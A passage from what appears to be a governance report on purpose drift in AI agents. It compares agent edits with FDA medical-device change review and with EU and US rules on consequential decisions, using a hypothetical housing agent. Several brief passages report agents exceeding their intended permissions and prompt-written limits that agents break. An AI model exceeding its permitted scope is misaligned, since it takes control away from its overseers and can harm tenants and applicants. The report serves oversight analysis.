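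The edit shows how far a change written in ordinary language can redirect a deployed system, although it was too sudden to count as purpose drift. It also shows that a review rule offers little protection if the platform lets people publish unreviewed edits. Anyone on X could see Grok's odd replies, but the public would not see the scores an agent sends to an internal team.

### Sorting edits by what they can do to the purpose

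Voria, Cannavale and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?*, plan to classify more than 10,000 edits using the standard categories of software maintenance, such as corrections and enhancements. The classification should clarify why developers edit instructions, but it won't separate harmless edits from ones that change an agent's purpose. For example, the housing agent's arrears score and a friendlier greeting would both count as enhancements.

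An owner can classify edits by the part of the agent they change, then ask how changing that part could affect the agent's purpose. No one has tested this classification. Each example starts with the housing agent as first approved, when it sorted tenants' emails and drafted replies for a clerk to send.

| What the edit changes | Harmless example | Purpose-changing example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Keep replies under 150 words | Rate how believable each repair complaint is |
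| Tools and permissions | Look up office opening hours | Close repair requests |
| Data sources | Add the new edition of the repairs handbook | Add neighbours' complaints about each tenant |
| Audience (who uses the agent or is affected by it) | Let a second clerk see the drafts | Process emails from people applying for a home |
| Output destination | Move drafts to a new inbox for the same clerks | Copy email summaries to the team that decides on lease renewals |
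| Approval steps | Have the clerk approve drafts in a different app | Send refusals of repairs without the clerk's approval |
| Model | Switch to a version that sorts a fixed set of past emails the same way | Switch to one that can assess photos of damage, which staff then use to decide who pays |

Each purpose-changing edit makes the agent's output influence a decision it didn't influence before, such as who gets a repair or a home. In the last row, the edit only makes the new use possible, and the purpose changes when staff start using the agent that way.

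Owners can make several kinds of edit as part of one change to an agent. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that 23.0% of commits revising a Skill also changed other parts of the agent's configuration, compared with 18.5% of similar-sized commits in the same repositories. A reviewer who looks at each edit separately can miss their combined effect. For example, a housing association might let its agent read neighbours' complaints when drafting replies, and also have it send summaries to the staff who handle lease renewals. Each edit might seem reasonable alone, but together they give the association a file on each tenant's conduct when it decides who may stay.

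### Business agents edited through menus

Most of these measurements come from open-source coding agents, and nobody appears to have published a comparable edit history for business agents that people configure through menus. Those histories may well look different. Programmers are used to saving versions and explaining changes, while a housing officer may have no reason to do either. But an office team may also leave a working agent alone for months. The companies that run menu-based platforms are best placed to measure the difference.

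The closest evidence from 2026 describes workflows at one point in time. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, analysed 6,003 public templates for n8n, a tool in which people build automated workflows by connecting boxes on a screen. In 68% of them, the model's output could reach an outside service, such as email or a database, with no human approval that the researchers could detect. Only 167 templates (2.78%) had at least one human approval step before an outside action. Many public templates are tutorials or demonstrations, and a company may add approvals after copying one. If it doesn't, the workflow may have no approval step whose removal could alert anyone.

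Organisations describe their own practice as more cautious. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 53% said their agents act alone on low-risk tasks but need human review for riskier ones, and another 24% said they keep a person involved in most tasks. The survey relied on self-reports, whereas Tang and colleagues inspected designs, so both results can be right. The Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, commissioned that study. The figure does not show how many violations followed an edit.

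Menus can also make an edit look smaller than it is. In *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2024) studied custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users configure themselves. People who build these GPTs switch on web browsing or file search by ticking a box, and can connect outside services through OpenAI's Actions. A fifth of the 4,592 Actions in the study collected ten or more items of data, so an owner who adds one tool may also change what information leaves the agent and who receives it.

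Professional developers also have trouble getting business agents to keep to their limits. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM, whose products included agents for customer support and corporate services. The developers typically wrote an agent's limits into its prompt as "policies", and eight raised the risk that the agent would break them. One said that "the constraints [to the agent] are not really constraints". The developers also lacked reliable ways to test whether their safeguards worked.

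## How medical device rules decide when changed software needs new review

Medical device makers have long faced the same problem as an agent's owner, because they keep changing products that someone has already reviewed. In the United States, most moderate-risk devices need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they go on sale. The manufacturer files a submission called a 510(k), and the FDA clears the device if it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A manufacturer that later changes the device must decide whether the change requires a new 510(k).

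Under the federal regulation, changed device software needs new review if the change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in the device's intended use. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) lists questions for applying the first test to software. A companion document, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), covers changes in use. Neither document is binding, and a manufacturer may use another method that satisfies the regulation.

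The manufacturer answers the questions itself. If it concludes that it needs a new 510(k), it can't legally sell the changed device until the FDA clears it. Otherwise it records its reasoning and releases the change, and the FDA may see that record only if an investigator asks for it.

The test covers changes that could make a device significantly better as well as worse. A manufacturer that intends a change to significantly improve patients' results will therefore probably have to submit it for review, whatever the later questions would suggest. Giving a change a modest name makes no difference, because the FDA treats patches, hot fixes and "tweaks" like any other design change.

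### The software questions in order

If the answer to either of the first two questions is yes, the manufacturer usually only has to document the change. A yes to any later question usually means the manufacturer has to submit a new 510(k).

The manufacturer first asks whether it made the change solely to strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device. One of the FDA's hypothetical changes, which encrypts a configuration file and adds a passcode and a timeout for remote users, meets this test. The FDA gives no example of a change that fails this test, but a manufacturer that discovers any side effect has to go on to the remaining questions. If a timeout also cut off a clinician during a procedure, that would presumably count as a side effect.

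The next question is whether the change only returns the device to the specification of the last cleared version. The FDA describes two cases that would look much the same to a user. In both, a laboratory analyser keeps details of its chemical reagents in a table, and when the table is full, the software merges new entries with old ones instead of overwriting them. In the first case, the specification was right but a programmer had made a mistake, so the manufacturer only has to document the fix. In the second, the specification itself was badly worded. The manufacturer has to rewrite it and add a separate database, so it must continue through the remaining questions.

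The manufacturer then considers new or changed risks. It probably needs a new 510(k) if the change creates or alters a hazard, the possible harm is serious, and the cleared device doesn't already control that hazard well enough. Serious harm includes an injury that needs professional treatment, permanent impairment and death. The FDA's example is a brain-activity monitor cleared to display two calculated measures. Adding a third measure needs a new 510(k), because an error in the new calculation could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. Removing a measure that customers did not use in their decisions creates no new risk, so the manufacturer can go on to the next question.

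The next question concerns risk controls, the features that prevent serious harm. For example, a surgical robot stops when its sensors disagree about an instrument's position, but it sometimes stops when nothing is wrong. The manufacturer can improve the calculation without a new 510(k) on this ground if the instrument still stops within the cleared distance. It must submit one if the change lets the instrument travel further before stopping, even if its own analysis found the new distance safe.

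Another of the FDA's examples is closer to the housing agent. A laboratory system relied on an operator to check for results with invalid specimen numbers. The manufacturer automated the check, so the software now withholds those results and displays a warning. The manual check was adequate and the automated one is meant to be better, but the change still needs a new 510(k) because a failure could cause a patient's results to be lost or replaced. By the same reasoning, replacing the clerk who checked tenants' scores would call for review even if the replacement worked better, whereas the housing team removed the clerk without a replacement.

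The last question is whether the change could significantly affect the device's clinical functions or the performance it needs for its intended use. If a manufacturer makes a laboratory analyser 20% faster by giving each sample less time to react, the change could alter the results, so it needs a new 510(k). Making the analyser 5% faster by moving samples into position more quickly doesn't require one, because the chemistry stays the same.

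Even if the answer to every question is no, the manufacturer should consider what kind of change it has made. Putting a new company logo on every screen may alter many software modules without affecting safety. A complete rewrite of a core algorithm may need a new 510(k) even if the claimed performance and known risks stay the same. The number of files or lines changed is therefore a poor guide to whether the software needs new review.

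If a manufacturer decides that a software change doesn't need new review and a routine test then produces an unexpected result, it has to go through the questions again. But if it decides that the change could significantly affect safety, it must submit the change for review even when every test goes well. An agent's owner could likewise require review of every change of purpose, even when test results are good.

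### Comparing each version with the last cleared device

For each change, the manufacturer compares the device with what the FDA calls the "original device", normally the version in its most recently cleared 510(k). A manufacturer might make six changes over two years, none of which needs a submission. When it plans a seventh, it should compare the cleared version with the device as it would be after all seven. If the combined effect crosses the threshold for a new 510(k), it should submit one, even if the seventh change is trivial. When it makes several changes at once, it should assess each one separately and then all of them together.

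The manufacturer judges the changes together by the same test it applied to each one: whether they could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or amount to a major change in intended use. The FDA offers no formula for adding changes up. Applying the test to the total avoids relying on a running score, which can miss a change in kind.

In the housing example, someone reviewing only the week-12 edit would have seen an internal team added as a recipient. Comparing the edited agent with the approved one would have shown that software for sorting emails and drafting replies now also read the rent ledger, rated tenants and sent the ratings to the people who handle arrears.

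A manufacturer that decides not to submit has to document the decision. The FDA recommends recording:

- what changed and why
- how the device now compares with the last cleared version
- which questions the manufacturer considered, and its analysis
- supporting documents, the date and a signature

Manufacturers should explain each decision well enough for an outsider to follow the reasoning, so ticking yes or no is not enough. The level of detail can vary, and a new company address needs only a short note. By contrast, Chakrabarti found that developers almost never record the reason for an agent's instruction.

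In one of the FDA's model records, the manufacturer of a tube used in heart-bypass surgery plans to remove the coating from a guidewire. The record also lists a new label layout from 2012, because both changes make the product different from the version the FDA cleared. The layout has no bearing on the guidewire, but listing the changes together lets a reader see all the differences from the cleared version in one place.

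### Drift across successive clearances

Once the FDA clears a new 510(k), that version becomes the baseline for judging later changes. A device can therefore change a great deal through a series of clearances, each for a modest change. This is the same problem as comparing each version only with the previous one, but on a larger scale and with an outside reviewer examining every cleared change.

Several rules limit how far a device can drift through successive changes. When a manufacturer submits a new 510(k), it should also describe earlier changes that did not need a submission, if they concern matters the first 510(k) would have covered. The reviewer can then see those changes as well as the one that prompted the filing. The limit on changes of purpose is stronger. If a change gives the device a different intended use from the device it is compared with, the two are not substantially equivalent,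 so the FDA can't clear the changed device on that basis.

That still leaves room for drift, because "intended use" means a device's general purpose. The more specific "indications for use" name the conditions and patients the device is for. A manufacturer may add indications one clearance at a time without changing the general purpose. An agent's owner faces the same risk at each re-review, and can reduce it by keeping the first approved purpose on file and comparing the agent with both that and the latest baseline.

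### The flowchart for intended use

Most of the companion guidance's tests for a change in use apply to the device's labelling, which includes its instructions. According to the FDA, labelling is often the hardest part of the decision, because a seemingly subtle change of wording can significantly affect how people use a device.

The manufacturer first checks whether it has changed the statement of indications or the contraindications, which state when nobody should use the device. It then checks the warnings and directions for use. A change to the indications, warnings or directions for use leads to more specific tests, and the results of several depend on which way the change goes.

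| What changes | More likely to need a new 510(k) | Less likely to need one |
|---|---|---|
| Condition treated or diagnosed | Adding a closely related disease | Dropping one of three cleared uses |
| User | Selling a prescription device over the counter | Restricting an over-the-counter device to prescription |
| Setting | Moving from professional care to the home, or from hospital to ambulance | Moving from an operating theatre to a recovery room |
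| Number of uses | Making a single-use device reusable | Making a reusable device single-use |
| Part of the body | Using bone plates made for limbs in the skull | Using them on a different long bone |
| Stated limits | Deleting a contraindication | Rewording one without changing its meaning |

Most changes in the middle column extend the device to new people, places or uses, while several in the right-hand column narrow its use. Lay users, for example, need different instructions from professionals, and a home has no clinical staff to notice a mistake.

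A device can gain a new patient population without any change to its statement of indications. In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer changes the directions from using the device "when symptoms occur" to using it once a day, even without symptoms. The device was originally for treating people with a diagnosis, but now it is also for healthy people who hope to prevent the disease. Because these people are a new patient population, the manufacturer probably needs a new 510(k).

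The housing agent's instructions could change in the same way. An instruction to flag anyone who mentions trouble paying covers only tenants who have raised the subject. If the owner changed it to "check every tenant each month", the agent would begin to assess a new group, tenants who had said nothing about money, even if its task and data stayed the same.

The manufacturer decides whether a patient group is new by comparing its demographics, diagnosis, prognosis, other illnesses and potential for complications with those of the cleared group. If any of these differ, the manufacturer will probably need a new 510(k). An AI agent's owner would need to compare other characteristics, such as whether the people affected have asked for help, how much they stand to lose and how easily they can challenge a mistake.

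The FDA considers a move from general to specific use among the most difficult changes to assess, because the specific use may seem to fall within what it has already cleared. The manufacturer has to ask whether the narrower use changes the risks, even if the old wording covers it. Agents with broad approvals raise the same difficulty. Approval to "draft replies to tenants" includes replies to tenants who are contesting an eviction, where a poor draft could do far more damage than in a message about a dripping tap.

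Deleting text can be enough to require a submission. In another example, a manufacturer removes a label warning that certain antibodies can distort a blood test's result. The test itself is unchanged, but the manufacturer needs a new 510(k) because users would no longer know about the risk. An owner who cuts a limit from an agent's instructions to save space should likewise expect a new review.

When the FDA judges whether an intended use has changed, it may consider evidence beyond the proposed label. The housing association would likewise need to look beyond the approved purpose to how the arrears team used the scores.

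### Clearing changes in advance

A manufacturer that regularly retrains an AI model could have to prepare many 510(k) submissions. To avoid this, it can include a predetermined change control plan in its original submission. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022.

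FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), says a plan should describe the changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also covers when a change still needs a new submission.

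The December 2024 version of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* explains the three parts of a plan in detail. The "description of modifications" lists specific changes and the performance expected after each. The "modification protocol" sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and tell users about the update. It also sets the pass marks before anyone sees the results. In the "impact assessment", the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will control the risks.

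The tests should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. Comparing only with the last version could miss a slow decline, and comparing only with the original could miss a sudden drop after several improvements. If a new version fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer should record the result and not release the change.

A plan must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA says the plan should generally keep it within the cleared indications too. A plan can replace later reviews only if the reviewer can judge the changes in advance. The reviewer can check whether the proposed tests and pass marks are suitable for a known use, but the FDA considers it difficult to assess ahead of time whether the device would still be safe and effective for a new one.

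The FDA illustrates which changes need new review with an example of software that raises an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided it still detects nearly as many real emergencies. In one scenario, the retrained model meets those conditions and the manufacturer can release it. In another, the manufacturer notices that the model can now also predict instability before it begins. To advertise this, the manufacturer needs a new submission because the plan contained no methods for testing predictions. A stronger model might similarly give an agent an unplanned ability by making its rough scores good enough to act on.

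A planned change can also fall outside the plan because of how the manufacturer carries it out. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings for a particular group of patients, as its plan allows, but can't use the reference standard it had promised and substitutes another. The company needs a new submission because the FDA had approved the change together with the promised way of checking it.

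Plans should also be short. In FDA's *Draft Guidance* (2024), a webinar on extending such plans to every kind of device, agency staff asked for plans to list a few specific changes and ruled out lists of everything a manufacturer might do. Similarly, a housing association could approve new editions of the repairs handbook in advance and test each one with a fixed set of questions. A reviewer could not test a permission as open-ended as "connect further data sources as needed".

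*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found these plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the researchers called this a possible missed opportunity and could not identify what was holding manufacturers back. Only 72% of the plans had public information that included a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. The procedure for advance approval is well developed, but its record is short, and the uptake figures don't measure whether devices with plans are safer.

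### Changes in 2026 and the European test

A new US quality system regulation took effect on 2 February 2026, incorporating the international standard ISO 13485 into the rules for how manufacturers control design, production and records. The FDA considers the new requirements substantially similar to the old ones overall. The test for when a change needs a new 510(k) is in a separate regulation, so it stays the same. But the 2017 guidance cites the old record-keeping rules by section number, and the FDA encourages manufacturers to check the current rules.

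The FDA also planned to complete its guidance on advance plans for all devices, and listed it among the final guidance topics in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum finalised a document on how regulators can adopt such plans (Al-Faruque, 2026, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*).

In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies certify most devices above the lowest risk class. If a notified body has assessed an individual high-risk device under the Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer needs that body's approval for changes that could affect the device's safety and performance or its conditions of use. A separate rule lets manufacturers keep selling certain older devices under certificates from the previous law, but only if they do not significantly change the design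 or intended purpose. As in the United States, a change of use can matter even when the software stays the same.

### How much the rules catch

The American rules depend heavily on manufacturers judging their own changes correctly. If a manufacturer wrongly decides not to submit a change for review, the FDA will usually find out only if it inspects the records, hears about a problem or notices what the company is advertising.

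Advertising is the easiest of these to see. In 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to Exer Labs, whose AI-based app Exer Scan screens for muscle and joint problems. The company had marketed the app on its website to "screen and treat" Parkinson's disease, tuberculosis and cerebral palsy, according to Citeline's *PCCPs, International Harmonization, Nutrition Labels And More AI Updates From FDLI*. Those claims were public, but an organisation that gives an internal agent a new use has no reason to advertise it, so a regulator or journalist would have much less to go on.

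Recalls provide some evidence about the review system as a whole. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of the devices were associated with 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Early recalls suggest that some faults were present from the start, and better control of later changes would not have prevented those. But the figures don't separate them from faults that updates introduced.

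The rules also do little about products whose makers never entered the regulatory system, as happened with many of Australia's AI scribes, because there is no cleared version to compare changes against. An agent that an office team sets up without review likewise has no baseline from which to measure drift.

### What carries over to agents

The comparison with a fixed baseline is the easiest practice to apply to AI agents, since an owner can save the approved configuration and purpose and compare any later version with them. Owners can also judge changes both separately and together, record their reasons for not seeking review, and treat a change of use as needing attention even when the software works perfectly. Agents need their own thresholds for when changes should force a re-review, because "clinical performance" has no direct equivalent in a housing office.

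The greatest difference is that AI agents lack an outside reviewer. A device manufacturer decides whether to submit a change for review, but it knows that an investigator may read its reasoning and that selling a significantly changed device without clearance is illegal. An agent's owner often answers to nobody outside the organisation, and the person who decides whether a useful new feature needs review may also want to keep it. Giving that decision to a colleague who doesn't benefit from the feature would help, though a colleague is less independent than a regulator and usually has less power to stop a launch.

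Agents also change much more often, sometimes every few days. Requiring a full risk assessment for each change would either stop the work or turn the assessment into a form that people fill in without thinking. The FDA's allowance for brief records of simple changes would partly solve this, but someone still has to recognise which changes are simple, and the housing team would probably have counted the arrears score as one of them.

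The FDA has one guidance document for software and another for labelling, because in most devices the code controls what the product does and the label describes how to use it. An agent's plain-language instructions do both. For example, adding "Rate how likely this tenant is to fall behind" changes both the agent's behaviour and its use. The FDA tells manufacturers to apply both documents when a change affects both software and labelling. Likewise, the owner of an agent should check almost every edit to its instructions for changes in function and in use.

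An agent's output is also harder to predict than that of most medical software. The FDA already accepts that manufacturers often can't calculate the probability of a software failure, and advises them to judge the risk by the severity of the harm alone if they can't estimate its overall probability. That advice suits agents well. The FDA's question about returning to specification is less suitable, because restoring last month's instructions won't necessarily restore last month's behaviour if the model has changed, and few owners have a specification detailed enough to show the difference. The FDA's examples of retraining rely on measures such as the share of real emergencies detected. An owner can measure an agent that sorts emails in a similar way, because a person can mark each answer right or wrong, but open-ended advice is much harder to measure.

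The FDA's procedure begins when a manufacturer plans to change its device. The arrears team used the housing agent's scores for a new purpose without changing the agent, so an owner who copied the FDA's procedure exactly would not have been prompted to review the new use.

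## Writing down the approved purpose and the decisions that count as consequential

A reviewer can compare a new version of an agent with its baseline only if the baseline includes a usable statement of purpose. Splitting the statement into fields helps the reviewer match each edit to the entry it affects. The housing association could have filled in eight fields like this before launch.

| Field | Entry for the housing agent |
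|---|---|
| Task | Sort tenants' emails into repairs, rent and complaints, and draft replies |
| Users | Clerks who answer tenants' emails |
| People affected | Current tenants who write to the association |
| Decisions the output may inform | Which clerk answers an email, and what the reply says |
| Decisions it must not inform | Action on arrears, eviction, lease renewal, or whether a tenant gets a repair |
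| Where output goes | The clerks' shared inbox |
| Data allowed | The email and the current repairs handbook |
| Which human decides | The clerk, who reads each email and can change or reject the draft |

Each of the team's later edits conflicts with this statement. Flagging tenants who mention trouble paying (week 3) and scoring them (week 9) both go beyond the task. The rent ledger (week 6) isn't on the list of permitted data. Copying scores to the arrears team (week 12) sends output to a new recipient, and dropping the clerk's check (week 15) removes the person who decides. The arrears team also began choosing eviction cases by score, a use of the output that the statement forbids.

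A conflict can still end in approval. The association might well have allowed access to the ledger, because tenants benefit from replies that quote the right balance. But someone would have had to amend the statement first, and could have asked what else the agent might do with payment records.

A statement as vague as "assist customers" would have permitted every edit. A statement such as "draft replies of up to 150 words for two named clerks, using the March edition of the repairs handbook" is too narrow, because a third clerk, an April edition or a 160-word reply would each breach it. Staff who have to approve a breach every few days will soon do so by habit.

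An owner can test a draft purpose statement against a list of imagined harmless edits and a list of imagined edits that would change the purpose. The statement is too narrow if it rules out a harmless edit and too broad if it allows one that would change the purpose. Details that could change without affecting how anyone is treated, such as reply length, belong in the configuration instead.

Vague wording also offers little legal protection. Under the EU's AI Act, whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its "intended purpose", which the provider (usually its developer) sets out in instructions, sales materials and technical documents. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider that presents a system as broadly applicable, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, has in effect included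 those uses in the system's intended purpose. Banning them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples promote them.

The field for the human who decides should say what that person has to do. An owner could borrow the definition of "meaningful human review" in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which requires a trained person who has the authority to override the decision, considers the primary evidence and does not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind it. The housing team never found out whether the clerk rarely changed scores because they were good or because the clerk was defaulting to them.

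### Which decisions are consequential

To list the decisions an agent must not inform, the owner has to know which decisions could seriously affect people. Four sets of official rules are a useful start, though each applies only to certain organisations and places.

The EU's list is in Annex III of the AI Act and covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system is high-risk only if its intended purpose matches one of the specific uses listed under an area, so most AI used in schools or workplaces is not high-risk. The Commission's guidelines on interpreting the list are still a draft and will not be binding. The final version is scheduled for the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026).

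Colorado's law covers decisions about education, employment, buying or renting a home, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services. California's privacy rules apply to "significant" decisions, including decisions about employment, finance, housing, and education, according to the National Law Review. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025, and it applies mainly to federal agencies. According to ML Strategies' *OMB Issues New Guidance* (2025), the memorandum's concerns include civil rights, civil liberties, privacy, and access to education, housing, insurance, credit, and employment.

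These lists overlap heavily, but a serious decision can still be missing from one of them. The European Commission puts AI that sets prices or assesses risk for health insurance in the high-risk group, but leaves out AI that checks whether a claim is valid or works out how much to pay. It acknowledges that the result might affect a person's enjoyment of the insurance. Colorado's list expressly includes claims adjudication. If an insurer used a tool like nH Predict to end payment for care, as the families in that lawsuit allege, the tool might therefore fall within Colorado's list but outside the EU's category for health insurance.

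The housing agent's arrears score is also hard to classify. Under the draft guidelines, evaluating creditworthiness includes assessing whether people are able and willing to pay for a service, and a score that determines access to housing counts as high-risk. But the guidelines exclude systems that only monitor a lender's exposure after it has granted credit, such as by looking for early signs of default. A landlord might argue that scoring existing tenants is similar, but that argument would be much weaker once the landlord used the scores to decide whom to evict.

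### How much influence counts

The rules differ most over how much an AI system has to contribute to a decision. An agent could be the sole basis for it, a principal basis, a substantial factor, or one influence among several. California's and Colorado's rules both take effect on 1 January 2027, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the two states as having "vastly different thresholds".

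California comes closest to a sole-basis test. Its rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. Faegre Drinker (2025) explains "substantially" replacing as using the output to make a decision without human involvement. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* would also have covered technology that "substantially" facilitates a human decision, but the agency later dropped that wording.

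The federal memorandum covers "high-impact" AI. Mondaq's *Watch what the federal government does, not what it says* quotes the definition, which requires the AI's output to be "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A decision can have more than one principal basis, so an official's involvement does not by itself exempt a system. Readers should check the memorandum's exact wording, because summaries vary. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* uses "a basis", which would cover more systems, while ML Strategies uses "the basis", which would probably cover fewer.

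Colorado's 2024 AI law, which the state repealed before it took effect, used the term "substantial factor", according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The law defined this as a factor that helps to make a consequential decision and is capable of altering the outcome, which is less demanding than the term sounds.

The replacement law applies when AI output "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a "de minimis" factor (one too small to matter) and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count. The threshold for "de minimis" is still in dispute. Colorado's attorney general asked for comments on both a low and a high threshold, according to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026). The October draft of the rules also contained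 a presumption of material influence. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked the state to narrow this presumption to the standard in the statute.

The EU begins with the listed use and then allows exceptions. Article 6(3) exempts a system that does one of four limited kinds of work:

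- a narrow procedural task, such as filing documents in fixed folders
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished
- detecting patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them
- a preparatory task, such as indexing documents before someone assesses them

Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the article's condition for exempting a system from high-risk status, "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The European Commission reads the exceptions narrowly. A chatbot that tells a benefits official an applicant's age can be exempt, but one that answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility is high-risk, even though the official makes the decision in both cases. Requiring a human to take part is not enough to qualify for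 the exemption. A system also can't be exempt if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their finances, health or reliability.

The draft guidelines are also unclear about agents. They treat linked components as one system if together they serve a high-risk use, so a lender couldn't exempt a summarising agent by giving the scoring to another agent that works with it. But a later passage seems to deny the exemption to any component of an agentic system, whatever the system is for. That would be much stricter, and the final guidelines should settle which reading is right.

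### One loan agent under five tests

Suppose an agent summarizes each home loan application on one page for a human loan officer, who decides whether to lend. For the federal test, suppose the lender is a government agency. The answers depend on what the page contains and on whether the officer also reads the application file. They are interpretations of the wording, not rulings. They also leave aside exemptions for particular businesses, which Zweifel-Keegan notes may exempt many systems from California's rules.

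| Test | Plain summary, and the officer reads the file | Plain summary, and the officer reads nothing else | Summary recommends refusal, and the officer reads the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: no human involvement | Not covered | Arguable | Not covered |
| Federal memorandum: a principal basis | Not covered | Probably covered | Depends on the weight the officer gives it |
| Colorado's repealed law: a substantial factor | Arguable | Probably covered | Covered |
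| Colorado's current law: material influence | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered if it affects the outcome |
| EU: a listed use with no exception | Probably exempt | Probably high-risk | High-risk |

The EU and Colorado give different answers when the loan officer reads only a plain summary. The draft guidelines have no example of a loan summary, but they include a system that summarises medical reports for an official who grants health benefits. The European Commission considers that system exempt because it only summarises and because the official must review the relevant information in the reports. If the loan officer stopped opening the files, the lender could rely only on the first reason.

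The Colorado General Assembly's law excludes AI that summarises information for human review, provided it doesn't produce a score, recommendation, prediction or other inference that materially influences the decision. The exception doesn't expressly require the person to read the original documents. A lender's officers could therefore rely on an agent's one-page summaries without bringing it under the law, but adding a sentence that recommends refusal could bring it under the law.

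The European approach seems to reflect the risk better, because even a plain summary can change a decision by leaving something out. Suppose an applicant missed three payments while in hospital and enclosed a letter explaining why. If the summary lists the missed payments but not the letter, the officer may refuse a loan that the full file would have justified. Under the draft guidelines, labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" is a value judgement that goes beyond a narrow procedural task. Any summariser makes a similar judgement about what to keep, so exempting it is hard to defend unless someone reads the full file.

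The wording of the summary can also affect whether the EU exemption applies. "Income fell from £3,000 to £2,400 a month in May" reports what is in the file, but "Income appears unreliable" evaluates the applicant's finances. That evaluation probably counts as profiling, which would end the exemption. An owner could shift the agent from reporting to evaluating by adding "note any concerns" to its instructions.

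### An internal line before the legal one

An owner who waits for an agent to meet a legal test will probably notice the drift too late. The loan agent could become high-risk under EU law without anyone changing it, as officers under pressure gradually stopped opening the files. The bank might then decide hundreds of applications with a system that nobody had assessed for that role. An earlier internal threshold would give the owner time to investigate the use, limit it or prepare a proper review before people's loans or homes depended on the agent.

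The legal threshold can also change while the agent stays the same. Colorado replaced its influence test before the old one took effect, California narrowed its test during drafting, and the EU's guidelines are not final. An organisation that works in several places would need to track all of these changes. If it applied one cautious internal rule everywhere, it would still have to check the law, but for fewer agents.

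The internal line can mark the start of a warning zone, made up of four activities that often come before a consequential use:

- **Ranking people.** When there isn't enough of something to go round, a low rank can amount to a refusal, as it did for homeless people whom local networks ranked by VI-SPDAT score. The European Commission treats AI that prioritises applicants for social housing as high-risk.
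- **Flagging people.** A flag may lead only to a human check, but the person flagged can face delay or suspicion. In the draft guidelines, AI that flags benefit claims for possible fraud is high-risk even though an official investigates each one.
- **Recommending action.** A busy decision-maker may follow most recommendations, and it is hard to tell afterwards whether they made an independent judgement.
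- **Summarising a person's file for someone who will decide about them.** The decision-maker may come to rely on the summary and stop reading the file.

An agent that enters the zone doesn't have to stop, but someone should find out who receives its output and what they do with it. The housing agent would have entered the zone in week 3, when it began flagging tenants, 12 weeks before the team dropped the clerk's check. Colorado's law would probably not have applied in week 3, because it excludes routine customer service triage that doesn't materially influence access to housing.

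The zone should cover only output about particular people that someone could use to decide how to treat them. Otherwise it would include every agent that summarises a meeting or ranks search results, and reviewers would soon ignore it. Even then, it would cover a good deal of ordinary office work, and nobody appears to have tested whether it would give enough useful warnings to justify the effort.

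It would also have missed some of the documented cases. Tessa gave harmful advice directly to users without ranking or flagging anyone. Australia's welfare agency had been flagging mismatched incomes for years before Robodebt, so its system was already in the zone when the agency removed the officer's inquiry. To catch changes like these, the owner has to rely on the statement of purpose, particularly the entries for the task and the human who decides.

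### Agents without a fixed purpose

A general-purpose agent may seem to have no purpose to drift from. Staff might use it to write a letter and compare job applicants on the same day, and its maker may have designed it for both. On this view, any purpose statement for the agent would be made up, and departing from that statement would not be real drift.

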